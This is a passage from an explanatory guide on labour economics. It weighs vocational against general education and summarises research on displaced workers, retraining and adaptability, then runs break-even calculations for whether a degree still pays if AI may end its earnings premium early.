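If the student has to change course, it will matter how much of her first training she can still use. Training for one occupation, which economists call vocational education, usually makes a first job easier to find because employers know what the person can do. A broader education, which they call general education, may keep its value longer because it makes new skills easier to learn when work changes. The apprenticeship and the nursing degree are vocational, and the quantitative degree is general. The computing degree is somewhere in between, since it is a university degree that mostly leads to one kind of job.

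### Employment at 20 and at 60

The best-known test of this trade-off is by Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2017), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle*. They used a survey from the mid-1990s that gave adults literacy tests and asked about their education and work. Their main results cover men aged 16 to 65 in 11 countries with large vocational systems, including Germany, Finland and Poland. Leaving out the control variables, they estimated:

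E = a₀ + a₁A + a₂A² + b₁G + b₂(G × A)

E is 1 if a man has a job and 0 if he doesn't, A is his age in years above 16, and G is 1 if his education was general. The employment gap between the two kinds of education is b₁ at age 16 and changes by b₂ with each year of age.

Hanushek and colleagues found that at 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational education. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points per decade, so from about age 49 the men with a general education were more likely to have a job. Vocational education had a larger early advantage and a larger later disadvantage in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many people train as apprentices. In the United States and three other countries with little vocational schooling, they found virtually no difference.

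An advantage at age 60 adds little to the present value of lifetime earnings calculated at 18, but German men with a general education also earned more from about age 30. Hanushek and colleagues estimate that men with a general education earned 24 per cent more over their lifetimes than men with a vocational education in Germany and 6 per cent more in Denmark, while in Switzerland men with a vocational education earned 8 per cent more. They suggest that adaptability was less valuable in Switzerland because its economy grew more slowly, though three countries are too few to test this.

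### Comparing different people at one date

The survey didn't follow anyone over time, so Hanushek and colleagues have to assume that, after adjusting for measurable differences, the younger men will eventually resemble the older ones. But the 60-year-olds left school in the 1950s and the 20-year-olds in the 1990s. If general schools used to take only the strongest pupils, the older men who attended them may have kept their jobs because they were more able, regardless of what they studied. This seems to explain part of the result, since the age of reversal rose from 49 to 54 when Hanushek and colleagues adjusted for literacy scores.

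Men with vocational training might also retire earlier because they want to, or because their work wears them out. Leaving out everyone who was neither working nor looking for work weakened the pattern in the 11 countries, and it was no longer clearly significant. Hanushek and colleagues reply that many older Germans who lose their jobs end up in early retirement, so leaving them out hides some of the problem. Physical strain doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a much larger German survey from 2006, the pattern remained after they dropped occupations where most people work standing up, and the reversal came at age 43.

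They also looked at Austrian plants that closed in the 1980s, because workers don't choose when their plant closes. They compared men from these plants with similar men whose plants stayed open. By this comparison, manual workers under 50 did better afterwards than office workers of the same age, and manual workers over 50 did worse. When they measured the fall in employment in percentage points instead, it was the same for manual and office workers over 50. The Austrian records also don't include education, so they used manual work as a substitute for vocational training. It is a poor substitute, because many office workers had vocational training too.

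### Following the same people

In *Earnings over the Life Course*, Golsteyn and Stenberg (2017) followed Swedes from 1978 to 2011 who had started a two-year vocational or general programme at about 16. Neither programme qualified them for an ordinary university degree. The researchers compared siblings of the same sex and adjusted for school grades. Men from vocational programmes earned 11.7 per cent more than men from general programmes at 18 to 21, but 7.1 per cent less at 39 to 48. For women, the vocational group earned 10.9 per cent more at the younger ages and 4.7 per cent less at the older ages.

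Siblings can differ in ways that grades don't capture, but such a difference would produce this result only if it raised pay at 20 and lowered it at 45. Impatience might do that, if impatient people choose the course that pays soonest and later put less effort into learning.

The main contrary evidence comes from Finland, where pupils apply to upper secondary schools through a central system that relies mostly on grades. *Labor Market Returns to Vocational Secondary Education* (Silliman and Virtanen, 2019) studied pupils who applied to both vocational and general schools between 1996 and 2000. Near an admission cut-off, a tiny difference in grades decided which kind of school a pupil attended, so pupils just above and just below the cut-off should be alike in other ways.

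Being on the vocational side of the cut-off raised yearly income at 31 by €1,285. But it raised the recorded rate of admission to vocational school by only 70.9 percentage points, so the effect of admission itself is larger:

1,285/0.709 ≈ €1,812

This is about 7 per cent of what these people would otherwise have earned. Admission had no effect on how many months a year they worked. In a later summary for VoxEU, Silliman and Virtanen report a gain of 6 per cent at age 33, with no sign that it was fading. The published version, Silliman and Virtanen (2022), projects that the lifetime return is unlikely to turn negative.

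Simple averages for all Finnish pupils suggest the opposite. Those from general schools began to earn more than vocational pupils at 27 or 28, and the gap reached €4,000 a year by 33. Much of that gap probably reflects who goes to which school. The cut-off results apply only to pupils with middling grades who were willing to consider both routes. Many of them would have been near the bottom of the class in a general school. The study followed them only to age 33, so it can't rule out the reversal in employment that Hanushek and colleagues reported around age 50.

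Other studies of young workers find that the early lead disappears. In a similar Swedish comparison by Sauermann and Stenberg, vocational schooling raised men's earnings until age 27 and women's until age 23, and for men the difference was close to zero after that. *A Comparison of Earnings Related to Higher Level Vocational/Technical and Academic Education*, which followed English pupils to age 30, found that in their mid-twenties, people with higher vocational qualifications lost their early lead over graduates.

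General education may pay off only where people keep learning at work. When Romania moved many pupils from vocational to general schooling in the 1970s, their later earnings didn't improve. Golsteyn and Stenberg point out that only about 10 per cent of Romanian workers received on-the-job training in 2002, compared with 60 per cent in Sweden.

### Who gains from each route

Averages can hide large differences between people. In *Vocational versus General Upper Secondary Education and Earnings*, Heinesen and Lange (2022) studied Danes whose choice between vocational and general programmes depended partly on how far they lived from each kind of school. They observed earnings at 28 and predicted earnings at 40 from the careers of older Danes. The table shows how much completing a vocational programme instead of a general one was estimated to change yearly earnings.

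| Group | Men at 28 | Men at 40 | Women at 28 | Women at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +$8,000 | −$8,700 | −$6,700 | −$12,200 |
| People who chose vocational | +$14,900 | +$3,700 | +$5,100 | +$8,100 |
| People who chose general | +$3,300 | −$17,300 | −$10,200 | −$18,100 |

On average, people who chose the vocational route still gained from it at age 40, and people who chose the general route would have lost a lot by switching. For those who could easily have chosen either, the long-term effect of the vocational route was small for women and for men who were weak at maths, but negative for men who were strong at maths. Most Danes on the general route go on to higher education, so the comparison is partly between having a degree and not having one.

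The student makes a similar comparison if she weighs the apprenticeship against her degree offers. These results suggest that she should give more weight to her own reasons for preferring one option than to the average for all apprentices. She should also check whether she could still take a degree after the apprenticeship. In Finland, pupils admitted to vocational schools were no less likely to eventually graduate from higher education.

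### How fast job skills change

A university degree can also teach skills that date quickly. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared the skills American employers asked for in online job adverts in 2007 and 2019. In 2019, 47 per cent of adverts for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been rare or unknown in 2007, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in education and law. About 16 per cent of the 2007 computing adverts asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as the animation software Adobe Flash.

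To measure the total change in an occupation, they added up the changes in how often adverts mentioned each skill:

C = Σ |p₂₀₁₉ − p₂₀₀₇|

Here p is the share of adverts that list a given skill. If a programming language's share rises from 10 to 40 per cent, it adds 0.3 to the total. Deming and Noray then averaged the scores of the jobs that young graduates in each subject held. Computing scored 4.06, the highest of any subject, while mathematics and statistics scored 2.85 and health 2.52. The health figure may be too low, because a hospital that hires licensed staff doesn't need to list the new skills they learned in training.

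Fast change lowers the return to experience because part of what people learn each year soon stops being useful. In Deming and Noray's model, a worker's pay in year t is:

w(H + (t − 1)a)(1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

H is what she learned in her degree, a is what she learns in each year of work, Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year, and w is the pay for each unit of skill. Suppose H is 10 and a is 1. After ten years, her pay has grown by 81 per cent if 1 per cent of tasks change each year, but by only 20 per cent if 5 per cent do. If the faster-changing career paid 40 per cent more at the start, the slower-changing one would pay more after about eight years.

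In the American data, computing and engineering graduates earn about 45 per cent more than graduates in most other subjects early in their careers and 33 per cent more at age 50. *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reported that this advantage fell by more than half in the first decade. The published version finds a drop that steep for people with other degrees who work in computing or engineering, whose premium falls from about 40 to 20 per cent within ten years. Computing and engineering graduates who work in other fields see their advantage grow. A computing degree may therefore keep its earnings advantage longer than the jobs it usually leads to.

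These figures compare people of different ages in the same years, so they have the same weakness as Hanushek and colleagues' survey. They also predate generative AI, which could make skills become outdated faster in occupations that used to change slowly.

### Who pays for training

A worker in a fast-changing job has to keep training, and Becker's theory predicts that she will pay for general training, which teaches skills that other firms also want, by accepting lower wages while she learns. A firm that paid for it would have to raise her wages afterwards or lose her, so it couldn't recover the cost. For example, if an apprentice produces work worth $30,000 a year and her training costs $12,000, a firm in a competitive market would pay her about $18,000. In this theory, firms share the cost of training only when the skills are useless elsewhere.

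An electrician's training counts as general here because other firms can use it. In practice, firms do sometimes pay for such training. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites earlier work by Acemoglu and Pischke showing that firms can afford to do so when training raises workers' output by more than their pay.

Singh and colleagues' model adds a loss that Becker didn't consider. In it, a firm has an AI system that does the work better than its less skilled staff, so letting them practise lowers output. If the AI gets 90 jobs in 100 right and a beginner gets 60, the firm gets 30 fewer right for every 100 she does herself. The firm may still let her practise, because it needs someone who can take over when the AI fails.

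If workers can't leave, the firm in the model gives the most practice to its weakest staff, who have the most to learn. If they can leave and firms pay similar wages, the firm also uses practice to attract people. It may then give the most practice to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, since extra skill is worth more to them at other firms. Beginners could get less practice in such a market, although the model doesn't show how common this is.

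Skills can also fade through lack of use. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using it to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

### When AI has general skills too

The older evidence comes from a time when machines took over particular tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests how much paid remote work AI can do, gives the example of people who did calculations for a living. Electronic calculators replaced them but couldn't do the new work they retrained for. An AI system with general cognitive skills might be able to do that work as well. In that case, a broad education would help students learn new tasks that AI could soon learn too.

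This argument is strongest for work done entirely on a computer. Even there, people may need broad knowledge to notice when AI is wrong. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which accurate AI advice makes people study less, until they lose the general knowledge they need for specific decisions. If employers still needed that knowledge, people who had it could become more valuable.

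AI might also make jobs broader. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm that gives one person several tasks has to pay that person for every skill the tasks require, while a firm that splits them up loses time handing work between people. When AI does a series of steps, the worker needs only enough skill to check the result, so a broad job should cost the firm less. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) recommends broad knowledge and one deep specialism, because someone has to know a subject well enough to catch AI's mistakes in it. Neither paper shows that graduates with this mix earn more.

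In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) provide the most direct evidence on pay. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they expect AI to compete more with book knowledge than with skill gained through practice. Suppose one worker has 10 units of book knowledge and another has 12, a lead of 20 per cent. If AI gives each of them 10 more units, the lead falls to 10 per cent, though neither worker has become less capable.

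One study compared American pay in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with pay in the least exposed quarter, from 2018 to June 2026. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling raised pay in the most exposed occupations by about 7.5 per cent. That return has since fallen by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. For someone with four more years of schooling, the pay advantage would shrink from about 35 per cent to 32 per cent.

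The return to an extra year of experience rose by about 0.26 points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 points for people 25 years in. Leaving out the technology sector made little difference. Only people with a job get these gains, so they don't help a graduate who can't find a first one.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues count years of schooling, so they can't distinguish a nursing degree from a mathematics degree of the same length or show whether general or vocational graduates lost more. If they are right about the cause, the old trade-off could partly reverse. Training in nursing or electrical work, which people learn largely through practice, might then hold its value better than a general degree taught mostly from books. A vocational course that mainly teaches people to use current software could lose value because AI can supply much of what it teaches and because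 the software will soon change.

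## How well people adapt when their occupation shrinks

Advisers who can't say which skills will last often tell students to be adaptable. Adaptability here means the capacity to move to other work without a large, lasting loss. It depends on a person's skills, savings, age and location, as well as her attitude. The advice assumes that people can change work without losing much, and that students can get better at doing so before they need to. Economists have tested both assumptions by measuring what people lose when their work disappears and how much retraining helps.

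### Losing a job in a mass layoff

The best-known estimate of these losses comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992). It studied Pennsylvania workers who left a firm between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there, and compared their pay with that of long-serving workers who kept their jobs. It concentrated on firms that had shrunk by more than 30 per cent, because workers who left them had probably not lost their jobs through poor work.

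Six years after leaving their jobs, the displaced workers earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 per cent of their old pay. Their earnings recovered very little after the third year. Their pay had also started to fall behind about three years before they left, so comparing only with their last year's pay would have missed nearly half of the loss.

Lost skills explain only part of this. Manufacturing workers who found a job in the same narrow industry still lost 20 per cent of their pay, about as much as the 18 per cent lost by those who moved to another kind of manufacturing. Those who left manufacturing altogether lost 38 per cent. Workers who stay in the same industry can still use most of what they know, so much of their loss must come from something tied to the old employer, such as seniority or an unusually good match, though Jacobson and colleagues could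 not tell which. A broader education would probably not have prevented that part of the loss.

Losses were also larger around Pittsburgh, where unemployment averaged 13.5 per cent in 1982 and 1983, than around Philadelphia, where it averaged 8.5 per cent. But even if the whole state had been as prosperous as Philadelphia, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 per cent smaller.

These results leave out people who had no wages in Pennsylvania for a whole calendar year, and they are of little use for judging what would happen to someone in her first job, who has less seniority to lose. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a study of young American men who lost their jobs, which found that they earned 18.3 per cent less than expected at first and 9.1 per cent less after five years.

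### When an occupation declines slowly

An occupation can also shrink for decades without a wave of layoffs. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed almost 900,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and employed in 1985. Some worked in occupations, such as typist and telephone operator, that later lost more than a quarter of their jobs in the United States. Most of these occupations also declined in Sweden.

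Over the 28 years to 2013, people who had started in a declining occupation earned 2 to 5 per cent less in total than similar people who had started in other occupations, and spent two to six months less in work. The 5 per cent gap is between people of the same age, sex, education, region and initial pay. The gap falls to 2 per cent when the comparison is also limited to people in similar occupations and industries.

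The Swedish average loss is much smaller than the 25 per cent in Pennsylvania, but it includes people who kept their jobs throughout, while everyone in the Pennsylvania figure had left a failing firm. If one worker in eight lost a quarter of her earnings and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be about 3 per cent. Swedish workers who lost their jobs may therefore have lost a large share of their earnings too.

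Slow decline still harms workers less on average, because employers can shrink an occupation by not replacing people who retire, and workers have time to move straight from one job to another. Most would have changed occupation anyway. By 2013, only 29 per cent of the whole group were still in their 1985 occupation, and starting in a declining one lowered the chance of staying by 4.5 to 11 percentage points. Gradual decline also damages the local economy less than a plant closure does, so there are more jobs to move to.

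The Swedish estimate of 2 to 5 per cent may understate the risk for students, because the study followed people who already had jobs in 1985. When an occupation declines slowly, the slowdown in hiring mainly affects newcomers, as it has in AI-exposed occupations in the United States. The study would not count the loss to someone who trained as a typist in 1990 and never found work as one.

Losses also varied widely between workers. They were largest among those in the lowest-paid third of their occupation, who lost 8 to 11 per cent. A simple model predicts the opposite. If workers could change occupation freely, the best typists should lose the most, because they would give up work at which they were outstanding and might be only ordinary cashiers.

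Edin and colleagues explain the result by adding the costs of finding a new job and the risk of being laid off. In their model, a worker's expected loss is:

L = L₁ − p(L₁ − L₂)

Changing occupation is not always a sign of adapting well. Suppose half of well-paid workers and half of low-paid workers leave a shrinking occupation, and those who stay lose 20 per cent of their earnings. If the well-paid workers who leave do so by choice, for jobs they are good at, and lose only 8 per cent, the average loss for all well-paid workers is 14 per cent. If the low-paid workers who leave have been laid off, search for a long time and lose 25 per cent, the average loss for all low-paid workers is 22.5 per cent. In the Swedish data, the lowest-paid workers were among the most likely to leave.

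Edin and colleagues give two reasons why AI could hurt people more than these earlier changes did. It may replace work faster, and it may reach highly skilled occupations, which the earlier declines mostly spared. People in those occupations have invested more in specific skills. Sweden also spends heavily on helping people find new work, although the researchers found similar but less precise results for the United States.

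### How skill distance affects pay

A move costs less when the new job uses the same skills. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, measured this with German surveys that asked workers which of 19 tasks they did, such as repairing, teaching or planning. The distance between two occupations is:

D = 1 − Σqⱼrⱼ / √(Σqⱼ² × Σrⱼ²)

Here qⱼ and rⱼ are the shares of workers in each occupation who do task j. The distance is 0 if the two occupations have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common.

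In an invented example with only two tasks, 90 per cent of workers in one occupation make things and 30 per cent teach. In a second occupation the shares are 80 and 40 per cent, and its distance from the first is 0.01. In a third the shares are 10 and 90 per cent, and its distance from the first is 0.58. In the real data, bakers and cooks are very close, and the most distant move is from banker to unskilled construction worker.

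Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 German workers. They calculated that displaced workers who found jobs in similar occupations lost 12 per cent of their wages, while those who had to move to very distant ones lost almost three times as much. Among university graduates who changed occupation for any reason, the correlation between pay in the old and new jobs was 0.35 when the occupations were nearly identical and almost zero when they were as far apart as possible. People tended to make their longest moves early in their careers, when they had less to lose.

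The measure's weakness is that it gives the same distance for a move from occupation A to occupation B as for the reverse, although direction matters in practice. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Neffke and colleagues (2024), who found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did.

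A short distance between occupations can also be misleading when the threat is AI. Occupations are close when they involve the same tasks, so a machine that learns those tasks may threaten both. A programmer could easily move into software testing, but that would not help much if AI did both jobs. For each of her four options, the student could list a few occupations she might move to and check whether they depend on the same tasks as that option.

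### Who has the means to move

Manning and Aguirre tried to work out which American workers could cope if AI did take their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, covering about 96 per cent of the workforce, on four things:

- workers' typical savings after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses;
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones;
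- how many jobs there are per square mile where its workers tend to live;
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They averaged the four with equal weight and ranked the results from 0 to 100. A score of 14 means the occupation's average worker is better placed than 14 per cent of American workers.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
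| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Software testers | 60% | 97 | 200,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical work, are in the bottom quarter for this capacity, and 86 per cent of them are women. These figures come from *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution.

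The scores describe people already in each occupation, so they could mislead someone about to join one. Software testers score well partly because they have had years of good pay to save from. A graduate who loses her first testing job may have debts and no savings, although her age is an advantage. Manning and Aguirre cite German research in which workers aged 51 to 65 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job four years after a mass layoff nearby, while workers under 50 had almost no lasting loss of employment.

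The four parts get equal weight for simplicity, but the evidence for them is uneven. Savings clearly help people pay their bills and search longer for work, but there is little evidence that a longer search leads to better pay. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened the search without meaningfully raising wages.

All four parts are also based on what happened when other people's jobs were mostly safe. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers who lose their jobs and move into child care. Child care has low exposure to AI, but it might become a worse option if enough of them moved there at once.

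### What retraining adds

Retraining is hard to evaluate because people who sign up differ from those who don't. They may be more motivated, or their pay may have hit a low point from which it would have recovered anyway.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) avoids this problem in studying Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that offers training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lose their jobs because of imports or offshoring. An investigator decides whether each group of laid-off workers qualifies. Some investigators approve more cases than others, so similar groups can get different decisions depending on who handles their case.

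Workers who took up the benefits gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who hadn't retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. But the yearly advantage shrank and was gone by the tenth year. Hyman thinks the new skills became obsolete, since most of the courses were short and vocational.

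He estimates a return of between 0 and 9.1 per cent a year after counting the costs of training, benefits and lost earnings, and considers this cautious. The workers' own return was much higher because the government paid for the courses. The programme also seems to have helped people leave struggling areas. Where unemployment was high, those who qualified were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

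Hyman describes an earlier evaluation of the same programme that was mostly negative. It compared trainees with similar unemployed people and followed them for only four years. Many of the trainees had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006 and were looking for work in the recession after finishing their courses, while the comparison group had looked in a better market.

Evidence on the main federal training scheme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, is more recent but uses weaker comparison groups. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues examined 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024, matching trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Hyman and colleagues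 attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, reports less encouraging results for the same scheme. In 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023, people rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many went back to their old field. Their pay often rose, but perhaps only because it was recovering from an unusually bad period.

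The two studies may disagree partly because Hyman and colleagues measured exposure to AI, while the DeepMind study measured how routine the work was. A bookkeeper who retrains as a care assistant might see a large change on one measure and almost none on the other. Hyman and colleagues also had a comparison group, which makes their estimate of the pay gain more convincing, though matching cannot account for unrecorded differences in motivation.

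### The programmes that work best and whom they leave out

The largest gains come from programmes that train low-paid people for particular jobs in well-paid industries. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a place, and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent and the gains lasted. Participants earned more mostly because they got better-paid jobs, not because more of them found work or worked longer hours.

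According to J-PAL's *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs*, the best programmes teach skills for a specific occupation and lead to a certificate that employers in the industry recognise. Katz and colleagues also identify soft-skills training and practical support alongside the course as common features. The programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation.

This screening makes the results hard to apply to everyone who might need retraining. The trials fairly compare people who got a place with people who passed the screening but didn't get one, but they don't show what the training would do for applicants who failed the screening. Those applicants may find it hardest to change occupation.

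Without a trial, screening can also make a programme look far better than it is. Slides from J-PAL North America (2022) describe the Pursuit Fellowship, whose participants earned $18,000 a year before the programme and $85,000 afterwards. If the programme had picked people who would have reached $60,000 without it, its real effect would be $25,000 a year, not the full $67,000 increase. J-PAL planned a randomised trial to measure the effect, and lists as open questions how the programme would perform with looser screening and at a larger scale.

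Scale may be the harder problem. A programme that trains 200 people a year can find them good jobs at local firms, but training 200,000 for the same kind of job could produce a glut like the one "learn to code" may have helped to create. Even small programmes don't always succeed. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy* reports that WorkAdvance, a trial with four training providers and 2,564 people, raised participants' earnings at only some of the providers in some of the first three years.

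Economists also expect fairly modest gains from a national retraining policy. Karger and colleagues asked them what would happen if the United States offered retraining to unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation. Under rapid AI progress, the economists expected the policy to raise labour force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point, or about 2.76 million people. That is less than a third of the fall in participation they expected by then in the same scenario. About 72 per cent of them supported the policy, but they gave it only a 10 per cent chance of becoming law.

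### Who chooses to retrain

Christopher Rauh, an economist at Cambridge, and Marta Golin surveyed nearly 4,300 American workers. Those who feared losing their jobs to automation were more likely to support unions and redistribution, but unlikely to plan to retrain or change occupation. In an interview in *The Economics of Transparency in Talent Markets* (Yeranossian, 2026), Rauh explains that retraining takes time and money and may not lead to a job. People who change occupation also give up their experience and have to compete with younger people whose skills are newer.

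This reluctance may be reasonable when returns are as uncertain as those in the trade programme. A worker of 55 would have only about ten years to earn back the cost of a course. The survey asked about intentions, and people may act differently once they have lost a job.

### Adaptability as a personality measure

Psychologists use "career adaptability" in a narrower sense. Their usual questionnaire is the 24-item Career Adapt-Abilities Scale, which Mark Savickas and Erik Porfeli published in 2012. People rate how strongly they have developed four qualities: concern for their future, a sense of control over it, curiosity about their options, and confidence that they can solve problems.

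In 2017 Cort Rudolph, Kristi Lavigne and Hannes Zacher combined the results of 90 studies that measured career adaptability. People with higher scores tended to do more career planning, feel more employable and be more satisfied with their work. The scores were also correlated with income, but that doesn't show that schools could raise pupils' future pay by teaching adaptability.

The correlations don't show that adaptability leads to success, because success may raise adaptability scores. Someone who has just been promoted has good reason to feel confident and in control. Other traits may also affect both. If self-esteem had a correlation of 0.5 with adaptability and 0.4 with job satisfaction, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) between adaptability and satisfaction, even if neither affected the other. And when people rate both their adaptability and their job on the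 same day, a good mood can raise both ratings.

To find out whether teaching adaptability raises pay, researchers would have to offer a course to some students at random and compare their earnings years later with those of the other students. Enough students in both groups would also need to lose their jobs, since the average pay of people who never had to adapt is weak evidence about people who do.

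Money may matter as much as attitude. Stuff, a South African technology site, describes a 2022 study of young Australians. Many started out in jobs at high risk of automation and reduced that risk by gaining qualifications or changing roles. Their success depended partly on being able to apply what they knew in new situations, but also on access to a computer and their parents' wealth. The student can work out how much she would have saved or owe at 25 under each of her four options, and how many months her savings would last if her first job disappeared.

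## Whether a degree still pays if its earnings may end early

Retraining helps only if there is other work worth training for. Some people think AI may advance so fast that even a first degree won't repay its cost. Nikola Jurković, who was active in Harvard's AI safety club, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career" (quoted in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*). A student can't know whether AI will automate her career that soon, but she can work out how likely an early end to her earnings would have to be before the degree no longer covered its cost.

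### Putting a number on an early end

Suppose a degree costs $120,000, including the wages she gives up, and brings an earnings premium of $20,000 a year for 40 years. These figures are invented. She discounts future money at 3 per cent, and each year there is a chance, h, that the premium ends for good. Its present value is then:

V = Σ 20,000 × ((1 − h)/1.03)ᵗ, summed from t = 1 to 40

The formula multiplies each year's premium by the chance that it has lasted that long. If h is 5 per cent, the premium has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, so the $20,000 due in the tenth year is worth about $8,900 today.

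The table compares the degree with a hypothetical short course that costs $15,000 and raises earnings by $6,000 a year. That gain has the same risk of ending as the degree's.

| Yearly chance of ending | Value of the degree's premium | Degree, after costs | Short course, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $462,000 | $342,000 | $124,000 |
| 5% | $228,000 | $108,000 | $53,000 |
| 10% | $138,000 | $18,000 | $26,000 |
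| 15% | $94,000 | −$26,000 | $13,000 |

The degree breaks even when h is about 11.7 per cent, which means the premium is expected to last about eight and a half years. The short course breaks even when h is about 26 per cent and the premium is expected to last less than four years. When h is between about 9 and 11.7 per cent, the degree still repays its cost, but the short course would leave her better off.

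There is a shortcut for other prices. If k is the cost divided by the yearly premium, and r is the discount rate, the break-even risk is roughly:

h* = (1 − rk)/(1 + k)

For the degree, k is 6. A higher price lowers the risk at which the degree breaks even. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*, a four-year American degree cost 40 per cent more in 2022–23 than in 2000–01, while the college wage premium hardly changed. If tuition made up $40,000 of the invented cost, a 40 per cent rise in tuition would lower the break-even risk to about 10.2 per cent.

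The calculation so far assumes the risk starts at graduation, but AI could also end the premium while the student is still studying. If the same yearly risk applies during a four-year degree, the break-even risk falls to about 7.9 per cent a year, although being able to leave partway would recover some of the loss. The fall is larger for longer training. Suppose a medical career takes ten years of training, costs $500,000 and brings a premium of $150,000 a year. It breaks even at a yearly risk of about 21 per cent if the risk starts when the student qualifies, but at only about 8 per cent if it starts when training begins.

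The yearly risk may also not be constant. A constant risk of 11.7 per cent a year would give the premium a 71 per cent chance of ending within ten years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 40. Many people who worry about AI think it will either transform work soon or not do so during their careers. If AI either ends the premium on graduation day or never affects it, the degree pays on average unless the chance of losing the premium is above 74 per cent. If AI would end the premium five years after graduation instead of immediately, that threshold rises to 92 per cent.

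Someone can therefore believe that early automation is more likely than not and still have a good financial reason to study. The economists surveyed earlier put the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 at only 14 per cent, and rapid progress wouldn't necessarily end the premium. Although studying may pay on average, at even odds she would still have a 50 per cent chance of losing the whole $120,000, which matters more if she borrowed it.

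### When everyone's pay falls

Whether a degree pays depends on the premium, which is how much it adds to a student's earnings, and not on her total pay. Suppose she would earn $40,000 a year without the degree and $60,000 with it. If AI halves everyone's pay, the premium falls to $10,000 a year, which is still worth $231,000 over 40 years with no further risk, so the degree pays. If AI instead cuts only graduates' pay, by a third, she earns $40,000 with or without the degree and loses its whole cost. The degree is a worse investment in the second case, even though she earns $10,000 a year more as a graduate than in the first.

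If AI ended nearly all paid work, the degree premium would disappear, and the wages she gave up to study might have been her only chance to build savings. This is a better argument for starting work early than the claim that degrees are becoming outdated, but it depends on what happens to wages first. *How not to lose your job to AI*, a June 2025 guide by Benjamin Todd for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a model in which wages rise about tenfold and then crash in the late 2030s, when machines take over the last human tasks. If people remain necessary for even 1 per cent of tasks, wages in the model keep rising. Even if the crash came, a student would be giving up fairly low wages now and could graduate in time for the high ones, so a coming crash doesn't always favour starting work early.

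Recent American data look like a mild version of the shock that hits only graduates. The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion* (2026) reports on a working paper by economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín. Graduates earned about 87 per cent more per hour than other workers in 2022 and about 78 per cent more in 2026. After inflation, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2 per cent while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3 per cent.

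In real dollars, the gap shrank by roughly 2 per cent a year. A premium that shrinks by 2 per cent a year has the same expected value as one with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year. In the invented case, that value is about $338,000. The gap would have to shrink several times faster before the degree no longer paid off.

AI may explain less than a third of the fall in the college wage premium. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post, reproduces the abstract of a study in which the premium fell by 0.051 on a logarithmic scale. Full exposure to AI, compared with none, was associated with a wage decline of 0.086 on the same scale, and graduates' average exposure score was 0.171 higher than other workers'. Multiplying these last two figures gives about 0.015, or roughly 28 per cent of the fall in the premium. The economists call their results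 "noncausal", and the blog's Tyler Cowen doubts that AI is driving the change at all.

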